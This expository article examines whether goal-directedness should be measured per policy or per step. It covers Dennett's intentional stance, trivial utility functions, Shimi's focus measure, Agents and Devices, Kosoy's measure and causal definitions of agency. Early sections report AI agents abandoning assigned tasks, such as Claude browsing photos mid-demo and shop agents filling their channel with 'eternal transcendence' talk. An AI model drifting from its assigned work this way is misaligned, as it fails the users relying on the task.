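# Should goal-directedness be measured as a graded, moment-to-moment quantity?

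## What goal-directedness means and what a measure of it must do

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is aimed at bringing something about. People apply the idea to animals, one another, thermostats and, increasingly, AI systems. It is narrower than agency, the capacity to act in the world. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness*, a wiki entry on a forum where AI safety researchers have long discussed the idea, calls it the property of "aiming at some goal" and says that the notion needs to be formalized. Several formal measures now exist, but they differ in what kind of thing they measure.

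An AI assistant might work steadily on a coding task for an hour, spend ten minutes on something irrelevant, then return to the task and finish it. Something close to this happened in October 2024, when Anthropic was recording demonstrations of its model Claude operating a computer. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude stopped in the middle of a coding demo and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a stranger case, in which the AI agents running a small shop in the company's offices found suppliers, set workable prices and made sales, but on some nights two of them filled their message channel with talk of "eternal transcendence". More forceful prompting eventually stopped most of that.

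Newer models stray from their goals less often, but they still do it. The AI Village, a public experiment, gave 19 models open-ended goals over nine months of 2025. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that OpenAI's o3 regularly dropped its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, and that the later GPT-5.2 had not done so. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put recent agents in charge of a fictional hedge fund and told them to maximise profit. They kept to that goal under pressure, but often drifted from it when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

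A single average of goal-directedness can hide differences in how assistants fail. Suppose the assistant in the example works for ninety steps, of which the first sixty are on task, the next ten are off task and the last twenty are on task again. Its average is 80/90, or about 0.89. A second assistant that has an independent eight-in-nine chance of being on task at every step has the same expected average, but its chance of going off task for a given ten steps in a row is only about one in 3.5 billion. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) makes a similar criticism of existing scores for goal drift, the tendency of agents to slide away from their objective. An agent may drift because its goal has dropped out of the text it is working from, or because it has lost track of which object the goal is about, even though the goal is still in the text. These faults need different repairs,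 and an engineer cannot tell from an aggregate score which one occurred.

An agent that wanders from its task may still be pursuing a goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall task. For example, an agent that needs several pieces of evidence keeps searching one topic after it has already found the key fact there. Each search is reasonable on its own. The agent scores low against the user's goal but might score very high against the goal of learning more about that topic, so a measure has to specify whether it concerns a particular goal or any goal.

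### Three questions in one

People arguing about the wandering assistant tend to conflate three questions: whether goal-directedness comes in degrees, what it is a property of, and whether it is a fact about the system or about an observer's model of the system. Answering one settles little about the others.

A measure of goal-directedness can take several forms besides yes or no. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a graded scale from a test that Chiappetta and Mahari built from American case law and philosophical writing on intent. At level 0 of its "purpose" dimension, a system merely reacts. At level 1 it can restate its goal, but others easily push it off course, and at level 4 it sustains self-directed agency across contexts. Averaging these levels would be a mistake, since the step from 0 to 1 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. The 0.89 above presupposes a stronger scale,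 with values that can be added and divided. A partial order would be weaker than the graded scale, because it would leave some pairs of systems unranked.

Goal-directedness can be measured for a policy or for each step. An episode is one run of a system from start to finish, and each step in it is a single decision. The trajectory is the record of the situations and actions in an episode. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives the system's action in each situation, including situations that never come up. If nobody retrained or altered the assistant during its ninety steps, it had one policy throughout, and that policy included looking at photographs when the screen showed certain things. Two people could agree about everything the assistant did, yet one who measures policies would give it a single score, somewhat lower because of the lapse, while one who measures steps would give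 it ninety scores.

The remaining question is whether either of them is measuring something in the assistant. Most discussion of this question goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will do what its designer built it to do. This is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, though they would need physics to predict what the clock would do if it were filled with liquid helium. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will use its beliefs to pursue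 what it wants.

Anyone can take the intentional stance towards a stone, but doing so adds no predictive power. Dennett's example was the lectern in his lecture room, which one could credit with believing that it stood at the centre of the civilized world and wanting badly to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put is always right, but everyone knew that already, and the observer chose the belief and desire to fit.

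Unlike the lectern, where the stance reduces uncertainty by zero, a chess program is easier to predict when an observer assumes that it wants to win. Most positions allow many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are any good, and the observer can discard the rest without knowing the program's code. Suppose there are thirty legal moves and the stance leaves six. If the observer treats the available candidates as equally likely both before and after discarding moves, the uncertainty falls from ln 30, about 3.4 nats, to ln 6, about 1.8. A nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm, and a fair coin flip carries about 0.69 nats.

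The thermostat lies in between. One can say that it wants the room at a certain temperature and believes the room is too cold, but the same device could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" is hardly about heat. Dennett imagined gradually adding to it, with an eye to spot shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. The more one adds, the fewer other jobs the device could do and the more definite its beliefs become. He found "no magic moment" between thermostat and person, only differences of degree, though very large ones. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition for attributing wants. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and no single physiological mechanism covers just those behaviours, so talk of what the animal wants unifies facts that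 the mechanical account leaves scattered. A simple thermostat does poorly on that test because one sensor and one switch account for everything it does.

Dennett argued that the choice of stance is free, but that how well the stance then predicts is "perfectly objective". He therefore rejected the view that goals exist only for whoever chooses to see them, though he admitted that his presentation had invited that reading. Robert Nozick had put to him the case of Martians who were such good physicists that they could predict every human movement from particles alone. Dennett replied that they would still be missing something real, because a stockbroker could order the same 500 shares with indefinitely many different finger movements and the effect on the market would be the same. He conceded that where behaviour breaks down there may be no fact about which desires a person has, and the assistant's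 ten minutes among the photographs may be such a case. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) has in its title the phrase that *True Believers* uses for the conclusion it resists.

### Why everything maximises something

The lectern example has a mathematical counterpart. Economists and AI researchers usually represent a goal as a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much a hypothetical goal-seeker would want them. But a system can maximise some utility function without being goal-directed. Grace (2021), setting out an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground. Its behaviour maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches.

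The construction takes one line. Let π be any policy without randomness, *h* the history so far and *a* an action, and define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Over an episode of *T* steps, π collects *T* points. A system that departs from π even once collects at most *T* − 1. So π is the best possible policy for *U*, whatever π happens to be. Random behaviour is no harder to accommodate: give every outcome the same utility, and every policy is optimal, coin-flipping included. "It maximises a utility function" thus excludes nothing, and any measure that lets the observer pick the utility function freely will award full marks to everything. (What this does to the claim that advanced AI must behave like a utility maximiser is a separate dispute.)

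A measure must therefore restrict the utility functions it allows or penalize complicated ones. One restriction is to admit only goals about the state of the world. This excludes the twitcher's tailor-made *U*, but also some real goals, such as never having broken a promise. One penalty is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object. The tailor-made *U* contains a copy of π, so it generally takes about as many bits to write down as π itself, and the "goal" gives the observer no shorter description. But a length penalty doesn't rule out a utility function that is the same everywhere, which has a very short program and also fits every policy. Such a function yields no predictions, which was also the problem with the lectern. The existing measures combine these remedies in different ways.

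### Being bad at one's goals

A measure can also go wrong by rewarding success. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the best human players, and its wins make it natural to say that it aims to win. Adam Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, asked what happens when AlphaGo loses every game to its stronger successor, AlphaZero. Its aim has surely not changed. A poor player who loses most games is trying to win as much as a strong one, at least until the play gets so bad that one wonders whether the player is trying at all. A discussion prompted by *Goal-directedness*, the opening entry in a research diary from a project that Shimi supervised, makes the same point with a zebra swimming across a river as fast as it can. How goal-directed the swimming is should not depend on whether a crocodile catches the zebra.

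Success is also a poor guide to which goal a system has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong objective may look competent and helpful because helpful behaviour serves that objective.

Shimi's remedy was a quantity he called focus. A goal *G* is a set of states, with a reward of 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. The measure uses the set of all policies that reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, could produce from that reward, including half-trained and clumsy ones. A system's focus on *G* is inversely proportional to its distance from that set of policies, where distance could simply be the number of situations in which the actions differ. A weak player close to some half-trained policy rightly gets a high score.

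The proposal soon had problems. If "half-trained" can mean not trained at all, every policy belongs to the collection and every system counts as perfectly focused, so Shimi needed a minimum amount of training and did not have a satisfactory one. Triviality also returned as a problem, because every system has maximal focus on the goal "any state whatever". Joe Collman pointed out that a system focused on fetching bananas would also count as fully focused on "fetch bananas or beat me at chess". Shimi responded by weighting each goal in inverse proportion to its size, so that a goal covering more states counts for less.

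Michele Campolo's example is the most awkward, because nothing in it is trivial. In a row of *N* states, an agent can only move one state on or go back to the start. One agent learns to reach state *k* and return, the other to reach state *k* + 1 and return. Their best policies differ in a single state, so they act differently in only 1/*N* of the states, a share that approaches zero as the row gets longer. Focus separates effort from success reasonably well, but by this measure each agent is almost perfectly focused on the other's goal, even though the goals are distinct.

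### What people have wanted from a measure

Shimi, Campolo and Collman also wrote a literature review that collects ideas and intuitions about goal-directedness and criteria for testing any proposed definition. Five requirements stand out in that literature.

- Not every utility function may count as a goal, for the reasons above.
- Describing the system by its goal should predict its behaviour better, or more cheaply, than a mechanical description does, and the advantage should grow with goal-directedness.
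- A more goal-directed system should adapt better when its surroundings change. Psychologists have drawn this line for more than fifty years between goal-directed behaviour and habit, which is quick and cheap but inflexible.
- A more goal-directed system should take account of consequences further in the future. This comes almost entirely from writers on AI safety. Dennett gives it no special place.
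- The ability to reach the goal at all should matter only up to some minimum, but efficiency in pursuing it should rise with goal-directedness.

These demands are intuitions, and some are stronger than others. The demand about efficiency is weaker than it looks. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a proposed AI design, picks at random from the top few per cent of actions instead of taking the best one, so that it doesn't pursue its goal as hard as it can. This makes it less efficient by design, but it is hard to say whether it is also less goal-directed. Some critics object to relying on intuitions at all. They would instead look for a definition under which the standard arguments about AI risk hold, and treat a failure to find one as evidence against those arguments.

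*Goal-directedness* adds that the measure should ideally be a number rather than a yes or no, and approximately continuous, so that a small change in the environment, the available information or the behaviour does not change the result much. It also expects the notion to break down for very simple systems. Saying that a ball "wants" to accelerate towards the ground is about as simple as describing the fall, so neither explanation is better. The continuity condition does not cover change over time, so a score could meet it and still drop sharply when the assistant opens the photographs.

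Adaptation is the hardest requirement to check for the wandering assistant, because the ninety steps don't show it. To check it, we would need to know what the assistant would have done if a file had been missing, or if the user had changed the task at step forty. Those are facts about its policy that aren't in the trajectory. Anyone who wants to score each step has to decide how much this unrecorded behaviour should count.

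## Measures based on prediction and compression

One way to include unrecorded behaviour in a score is to find the best description of the system and check whether it names a goal. "Takes the shortest route to the exit" fits the recorded maze and also predicts what the system would do in the next one. On this view, a system is goal-directed to the extent that naming a goal gives a short and accurate description of what it does. The physicist Max Tegmark gives a similar definition, in which behaviour is goal-oriented if it is easier to explain by its effects than by its causes. Newton's laws give the simplest explanation of a football's flight, while the player's kick is easier to explain as an attempt to score.

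Information theory measures a description's length and its accuracy in the same unit, bits. If a model gave the actual behaviour probability *p*, encoding the behaviour with that model takes about −log₂ *p* bits, plus the bits needed to state the model. A goal-based description is better if it takes fewer bits in total than the best description without a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also scores prediction, but its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictive accuracy with chance rather than with the best description without a goal.

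### Agents against devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's stances into two competing families of hypotheses. A device hypothesis maps a system's past inputs and actions directly to probabilities for its next action. An agent hypothesis gives the system a utility function and assumes that it mostly takes the actions that serve that function best. Either kind can describe any system, but one description may be much longer than the other. For AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead, the device description is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the agent description is just that it chooses moves to win at Go.

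Each family contains many hypotheses, so the measure averages over them. Write *x* for the inputs and *y* for the actions. The device mixture gives each device *d* a prior weight *w_d*, and the agent mixture gives each candidate utility function *u* a prior weight *w_u*:

$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x).$$

If the observer starts with equal confidence in the two families, Bayes' rule gives

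$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

A single wrong move would rule out a perfect agent, so the policies π_u include errors. At each step the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks evenly among the remaining actions. The observer doesn't know ε and averages over every value from 0 to 1. Suppose that each step has one best action out of *A*, and that the system takes it *k* times in *T* steps. Then

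$$\pi_u(y\mid x)=\int_0^1(1-\varepsilon)^k\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{A-1}\right)^{T-k}d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{(A-1)^{T-k}}\cdot\frac{1}{T+1}\cdot\binom{T}{k}^{-1}.$$

In a small example, a system takes ten steps, with four actions available at each. Four candidate goals have equal weights, and for one of them the system takes the single best action nine times. Under that goal, the record has a probability of 1/3 × 1/11 × 1/10, or 1/330. With its weight of 1/4, the goal contributes 1/1320, about 0.00076, to the record's total probability, and the other goals can only add to that.

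The simplest kind of device has one context, so it ignores its surroundings. It takes each of the four actions with a fixed probability, and the observer again averages over all possible values of these probabilities. If the nine good moves were all "right" and the stray move was "up", the average probability of these moves is 3! × 9! × 1! / 13!, or about 0.00035. The probability of "agent" is therefore at least 0.68. This device is less likely to produce a path with a corner. With five moves right, four up and one stray move left, the average drops to about 0.000003, and the probability of "agent" rises above 0.99.

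The result also depends on how many goals the observer considers. With nine equally weighted goals instead of four, only one of which fits, the agent figure falls to about 0.00034 and the device figure becomes slightly higher, even though the system's behaviour is the same. A constant utility function fits every policy but gains no advantage from this. It makes all four actions equally good at every step, so the agent model spreads its probability evenly over them, and the record gets only one eleventh of the probability that blind guessing would give it.

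### Walls and balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the measure on a gridworld, a grid of squares with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moves up, down, left or right, and the candidate goals are the four balloons. The devices react only to the triangle's last move and to what is in the square ahead, which gives 24 possible contexts and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The experimenters chose the triangle's paths by hand, so the experiment tests whether the measure agrees with intuition in a few cases.

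The table gives the cost of each path under the two mixtures, in nats. A lower cost means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
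| Changing balloons, one goal allowed | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Changing balloons, switches allowed | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The rule "When there is a wall in front, turn" describes the wall-follower so concisely that adding a goal of avoiding walls doesn't improve the description. The agent description still fit the roundabout route better, although the route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, so a system can score as an agent without taking the shortest path. Neither family describes random moves well. Blind guessing would take 100 × ln 4, about 138.6 nats, which is less than either mixture needs. The measure still gives a 92 per cent probability of "device" because it has no third option.

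For the path that changed balloons, the researchers used a switching prior. After step *t*, the model keeps the current goal with probability *t*/(*t* + 1) and otherwise draws again from the list, so switches become less likely as the episode goes on. If the system never switches, this adds at most ln(*t* + 1) nats to the description. Each switch adds roughly that much again, plus the nats needed to specify the new goal. With four goals, a switch at step 20 adds about 4.4 nats. A new goal that predicts every move perfectly saves ln 4, or 1.4 nats, a step compared with guessing, so it makes up for the switch in four steps. The description of a system as an agent therefore stays short if the system rarely changes goals, but not if it changes them every second step. In the experiment, the switching prior turned a 28-nat lead for "device" into a 34-nat lead for "agent".

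The same calculation applies to the assistant that looked at photographs for ten of its ninety steps, assuming four possible actions at each step and four candidate goals, one of which is looking at photographs. Describing the record takes about 46 nats if the coding task is the only goal and the lapse is ten errors. It takes at most 21 nats if the assistant switched goals twice and made no errors. By this measure, the lapse is therefore better described as a short period of pursuing another goal, with goal-directedness undiminished. If looking at photographs were not among the candidate goals, the same ten steps would count as errors.

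### Confidence is not degree

The probability of "agent" runs from 0 to 1, but it measures the observer's confidence rather than the system's degree of goal-directedness. The direct path to the magenta balloon gave odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of "agent", and the roundabout path to the blue one gave about 98,000 to 1. The clumsier path scores higher because it happened to supply more evidence. Even if the agent description is better by only a tenth of a nat per step, the odds reach 22,000 to 1 after a hundred steps and keep growing. Over a long enough record, nearly every system ends up close to 0 or 1, whether its goal-directedness is strong or slight. The logarithm of the odds would make a better graded quantity, and an observer can divide it among the steps, because the code length under each description builds up one step at a time.

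The model of error is also crude. An average chess player loses to a grandmaster by overlooking a threat or misjudging a position, not by occasionally playing a random legal move. Dennett's stance accounts for such errors by attributing false beliefs to the player. The general version of *Agents and Devices* lets an agent be uncertain about its environment, but the agents modelled in the gridworld know the map perfectly and make only random errors. A system with a clear goal and a mistaken map would therefore look unreliable, or like a device.

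### From four goals to all of them

The gridworld results depend on someone having picked four sensible goals. To avoid needing such a list, Orseau and colleagues suggest including every computable device and every computable reward function in the mixtures. The Solomonoff prior gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. If some program of ℓ bits describes the system correctly, the mixture's total prediction loss exceeds that program's by at most ℓ bits, however long the record.

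The measure was built to tell agents from devices, but its strong guarantee about prediction doesn't carry over to that task. Some device programs are interpreters, which take any utility function, work out the best action and perform it. If the shortest interpreter takes *c* bits, every agent can also be described as a device with at most *c* extra bits. The odds in favour of "agent" can then never exceed 2^*c*, no matter how long the system pursues its goal.

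A speed prior penalizes computing time as well as length, so the interpreter is heavily penalized. But this creates the reverse problem, because the agent hypotheses get their best actions worked out with no penalty for the computation. If every device fits some utility function, everything starts to look like an agent. The paper suggests doubling the penalty on goals, for example by giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ. It doesn't derive the factor of two, and the penalty applies to genuine goals as well as contrived ones. The doubling reduces the weight of a goal that takes 100 bits to state by a further factor of about 10³⁰. The experiments used neither prior, so they don't show how well this remedy works.

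Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, had already applied Bayes' theorem to a related question. His purpose was ethical. He wanted to say what it would mean to satisfy the preferences of everything in a world, without being told in advance which parts of it are agents. His worlds are cellular automata, grids of cells that change by fixed rules, and any pattern of cells *s* may have preferences:

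$$P(u\mid s)=\frac{P(s\mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}.$$

*P*(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise *u* would have picked the pattern *s*. *P*(*u*) is higher for utility functions with shorter descriptions. The formula includes no rival "device" hypothesis. A meaningless pattern is supposed to get a high probability only for constant utility functions, which don't affect any decision. The formula also handles accidental effects. Entropy rises around almost any object, so a great many patterns would serve someone who wanted more entropy, and each gets only a small share of the probability. Oesterheld acknowledges that the priors are subjective and that the pattern has no "true intentions" for the calculation to uncover.

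### How easily a goal fits

These methods work only if short descriptions are given extra weight. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, showed that the problem with tailor-made utility functions also applies to beliefs. They combine an imagined environment and a signal of success into a "teleo-environment", which represents what an observer says the system believes and wants. The system is optimal if it maximises the probability of succeeding at least once. Every deterministic policy is the unique optimal policy for some teleo-environment, because an observer can always attribute to the system the belief that any departure from what it actually does will make success impossible.

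McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", since an observer cannot detect agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for something. They present it as a challenge to *Agents and Devices*. The challenge is fair, but a prior over goals partly meets it, because the contrived belief takes a long description. Their own framework has no such prior, and they accept that it cannot rank one attribution above another. They suspect that the answer lies in limits on reasoning. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, made a similar choice. They check whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with beliefs and goals instead of comparing how well different stances predict its behaviour.

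In this framework, if a policy is optimal for one goal-and-belief attribution at the start, the rest of the policy after any number of steps is optimal for an updated version of that attribution. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system reasons as if it had not yet succeeded. Suppose a system can't tell whether it has already succeeded. There is a 90 per cent chance that it has, in which case action A would bring a second success. Otherwise, it needs action B to succeed. Only the first success counts, so it should choose B every time. An observer can therefore keep updating a single attribution through a whole episode, although many others fit equally well at each step. This is not possible for some systems with limited memory.

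### Goals as short descriptions

Michele Campolo argued that short descriptions and goals should go together. A lookup table lists an action for every observation. Most such tables have no pattern, so the shortest program that produces one is about as long as the table itself. For a maze of 10,000 squares with four possible moves, that is 2 bits a square, or 20,000 bits. But if a policy was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for reaching the exit, it can be reconstructed from the map, the training procedure and a rule for recognising the exit. Given the map, a maze of a million squares needs no longer a rule, while the table grows to two million bits. If the reward were a different arbitrary number on every square, the description would not be shorter, because that reward function is itself a table.

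The argument is more about a design, a recipe that yields a policy in each environment, than about the policy in any one environment. This links short descriptions to adaptation. In Rohin Shah's example, two tic-tac-toe players make identical moves, but one works them out from the rules and the other looks them up in a table. If the winning condition changes, only the player that works from the rules still wins.

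A short description alone doesn't make a policy goal-directed, however. "Always do A" is about as short as a policy can be, but it has no obvious aim. Campolo agreed that such a system isn't goal-directed, because it does nothing to make sure it can still do A if something gets in the way. A commenter suggested that a goal may have to concern the world, not just the system's own output. Campolo doubted that this is true of every goal, but he thought the distinction was useful in this case. Both conditions are sensible, but a policy's description length doesn't show whether it meets either one.

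*Agents and Devices* can assign the same policy a different probability of being an agent depending on the surroundings. Suppose the triangle always moves right for ten steps. If there is a balloon straight ahead, so that "right" is the one best move throughout, the agent mixture gives these moves a probability of at least 1/44 and the one-context device gives them 0.0035. The probability of "agent" is then about 0.87. If "right" is never the best move towards any balloon, it is about 0.0004. The system is the same in both cases, but the first record contains no situation in which a fixed habit and a goal would lead to different moves.

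Description length also leaves out how hard a system pursues its goal. A quantilizer, which is designed to settle for less than the best action, takes only slightly more text to describe than a system that always picks the best one. Description length ignores computation time too. Suppose a chess program has 100 bytes of code to recognise checkmate, 50,000 bytes of training code and a trained network of a billion bytes. If the training is reproducible, the network's description length is no more than about 50,000 bytes, because a program could repeat the whole training run and then play. This limit holds even if the run takes a year.

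### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programme aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, proposed a measure that handles several of these cases. It compares the complexity of a policy with the complexity of the goal and beliefs that are supposed to explain it. Let ζ be the beliefs an observer attributes to the system about its environment, ζ₀ the Solomonoff prior, and *K* description length. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are some ζ and some utility function *U* such that, for every policy π′,

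$$\text{if}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]\quad\text{then}\quad K(\pi')\ \ge\ D_{KL}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+K(U)+g.$$

The expectations measure how well each policy does by the attributed goal and beliefs. *D*_KL measures how far those beliefs depart from the default ζ₀, and so how contrived they are. In words, any policy that does at least as well as π must be at least *g* bits more complex than the beliefs and the utility function together. If the simplest such policy takes 1,000 bits, the utility function 100 and the beliefs 50, then *g* is 850 on this reading.

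The tailor-made utility function contains a copy of π, so *K*(*U*) is about 1,000 too. Since π is itself one of the policies that do at least as well as π, *g* can't exceed *K*(π) − *K*(*U*), which is about zero. An observer who hides the copy in the beliefs instead, by having the system expect disaster from every other move, incurs a larger *D*_KL penalty. A constant utility function doesn't give a high *g* either, because every policy does equally well by it, including the shortest. The policy "always do A" scores low whatever utility function and beliefs the observer assigns, since *g* can never be much larger than *K*(π), which is small for this policy.

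A goal that takes longer to describe therefore lowers the system's score. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue, so a longer description raises the agent's rating.

Kosoy at first thought her definition could not use description length. The phrase "the best policy for *U* and ζ" itself describes the policy, and its length is *K*(*U*) + *K*(ζ) plus a constant. An optimal policy could therefore never be much more complex than its goal and beliefs, and *g* would always be small, so she replaced *K* with a broader measure, *C*. This combines the length of the program with the time and memory needed to prepare the policy and run it. Under this version, a policy scores highly by solving a problem that is much harder to solve than to state.

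She later corrected the argument. The Solomonoff prior averages over computable hypotheses, but no program can compute the average itself. A short phrase like "the best policy for *U* and ζ" may therefore describe a policy that no program can carry out, so its length puts no limit on *K*. The definition makes sense with description length alone after all. Kosoy calls a policy perfectly goal-directed when *g* is infinite, meaning that no computable policy does as well. The model for such a policy is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that maximises expected utility under the Solomonoff prior. Any policy a computer can run has a finite *g*.

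Much of what matters about the measure is still conjecture. Flipping coins easily produces a policy with an enormous *K*, so the measure would be worthless if such policies scored well. Kosoy conjectured that high scores are unlikely to arise by chance. Specifically, if a random process picks the policy, the expected score should be at most proportional to the complexity of that process. She also conjectured that a policy with a high enough score has a well-defined goal, in the sense that any two combinations of goal and beliefs that explain the policy well must recommend nearly equivalent behaviour. She came to think that her formal statement of this second conjecture was false, though some other version might hold.

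Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, presented a successor called ADAM, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, which scores a policy higher for doing well by some utility function and lower if that reading is contrived. She loosely interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. She offered ADAM partly as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), the best-known argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal a utility function. ADAM does exclude the contrived function that rewards a policy for being itself, but finding a unique good function is harder. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, the two must agree locally, up to scale. In the comments, a reader asked about a Go program whose utility for some weird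 losing position was −1.01 instead of −1, which would leave the winning strategy the same. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false", since one can change a utility function freely after moves the policy never makes.

Another comment raises a more fundamental objection, that some very strong optimisers are short programs. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every continuation needs only the rules and a few lines of search, so its *g* cannot be much larger than the length of that code. More generally, a brief program can approximate AIXI using an astronomically large amount of computation, because specifying a huge number takes few bits. Such a system would pursue its goal very effectively but get a modest score. Kosoy accepted the point and said that she expects the version that ignores computation to be only a toy model. The correction that made description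 length workable was mathematically sound, but the broader quantity *C* looks like the better measure of what people mean by goal-directedness.

### Which machine, and who computes it?

Description length depends on the programming language, or reference machine. Changing the language changes *K* by no more than a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages, and the same holds for *g*. This is an advantage over an earlier measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores a policy by its expected utility under the Solomonoff prior. On some machines, the policy with the highest Legg–Hutter score behaves stupidly, such as by repeating one action forever because the prior makes every other action seem likely to lead to a permanently bad state.

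The constant can still be large compared with the scores. If it is 500 bits, two systems that score 200 and 400 on one machine may rank in the opposite order on another. Comparisons are reliable only when the gap between scores is much bigger than the constant, so the measure is of little use for simple systems such as thermostats.

*K* also can't be computed in general. If a program could compute it, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose shortest description is over a million bits. That short program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. An ordinary file compressor gives an upper limit on *K*, which is enough for many purposes but not for *g*. Because *g* subtracts one complexity from another, its true value could be larger or smaller than the difference between their upper limits. Even finding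 which policies do at least as well as π can require expectations under a prior that no program can compute exactly. *Agents and Devices* avoids these problems in its experiments by considering only four goals and 24 contexts. Anyone can reproduce its numbers on a laptop, but they hold only for an observer who has settled on those goals and contexts.

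## Measures based on causal models

A record of behaviour doesn't show what a system would have done if its actions had led to different results. An experimenter can find out by changing those results and watching how the system behaves. This requires a model of what affects what, which researchers usually draw as a causal graph. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Each node also has a rule that gives the probabilities of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. An intervention sets a node's value regardless of the arrows into it and leaves every other node's rule unchanged. Interventions distinguish causes from mere signs. For example, a falling barometer is associated with storms, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one.

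### Agents as systems that adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, used interventions to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The definition is partly a reply to *Agents and Devices*, whose compression test is based only on a system's actual behaviour and so may classify the rock as having a goal.

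Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese chooses right.

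A graph of one round has three nodes: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues pair each node with a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that determines the node's value. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be. If the mouse plays many rounds, changing a mechanism changes it in all of them, so the mouse has time to learn. Changing an ordinary variable affects a single round after the mouse has finished learning, so it can no longer adapt.

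The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and holds the others fixed. If the cheese is now on the left nine times in ten, the mouse learns to go left, so the experimenter draws an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four, it again does better by going left, so the experimenter draws an arrow from the ice mechanism too.

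So far the mouse might care about the cheese or about where it stands. To find out which, the experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese, for example by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. The cheese passes this test because it affects nothing else in the model. The experimenter also cuts the link from the mouse's choice to its position. If the mouse was adapting for the sake of the consequences, it should then stop responding to the cheese's location as well. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow "terminal" if it remains after the first kind of cut and disappears after the second. Such an arrow leads from the mechanism of something the system values to the mechanism of a decision.

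The procedure gives a yes-or-no answer. It classifies a variable as a decision if at least one terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and it draws an arrow for any difference in behaviour, however small. A mouse that went right 90 per cent of the time before the change and 89 per cent afterwards would count as an agent, and so would one that reversed completely.

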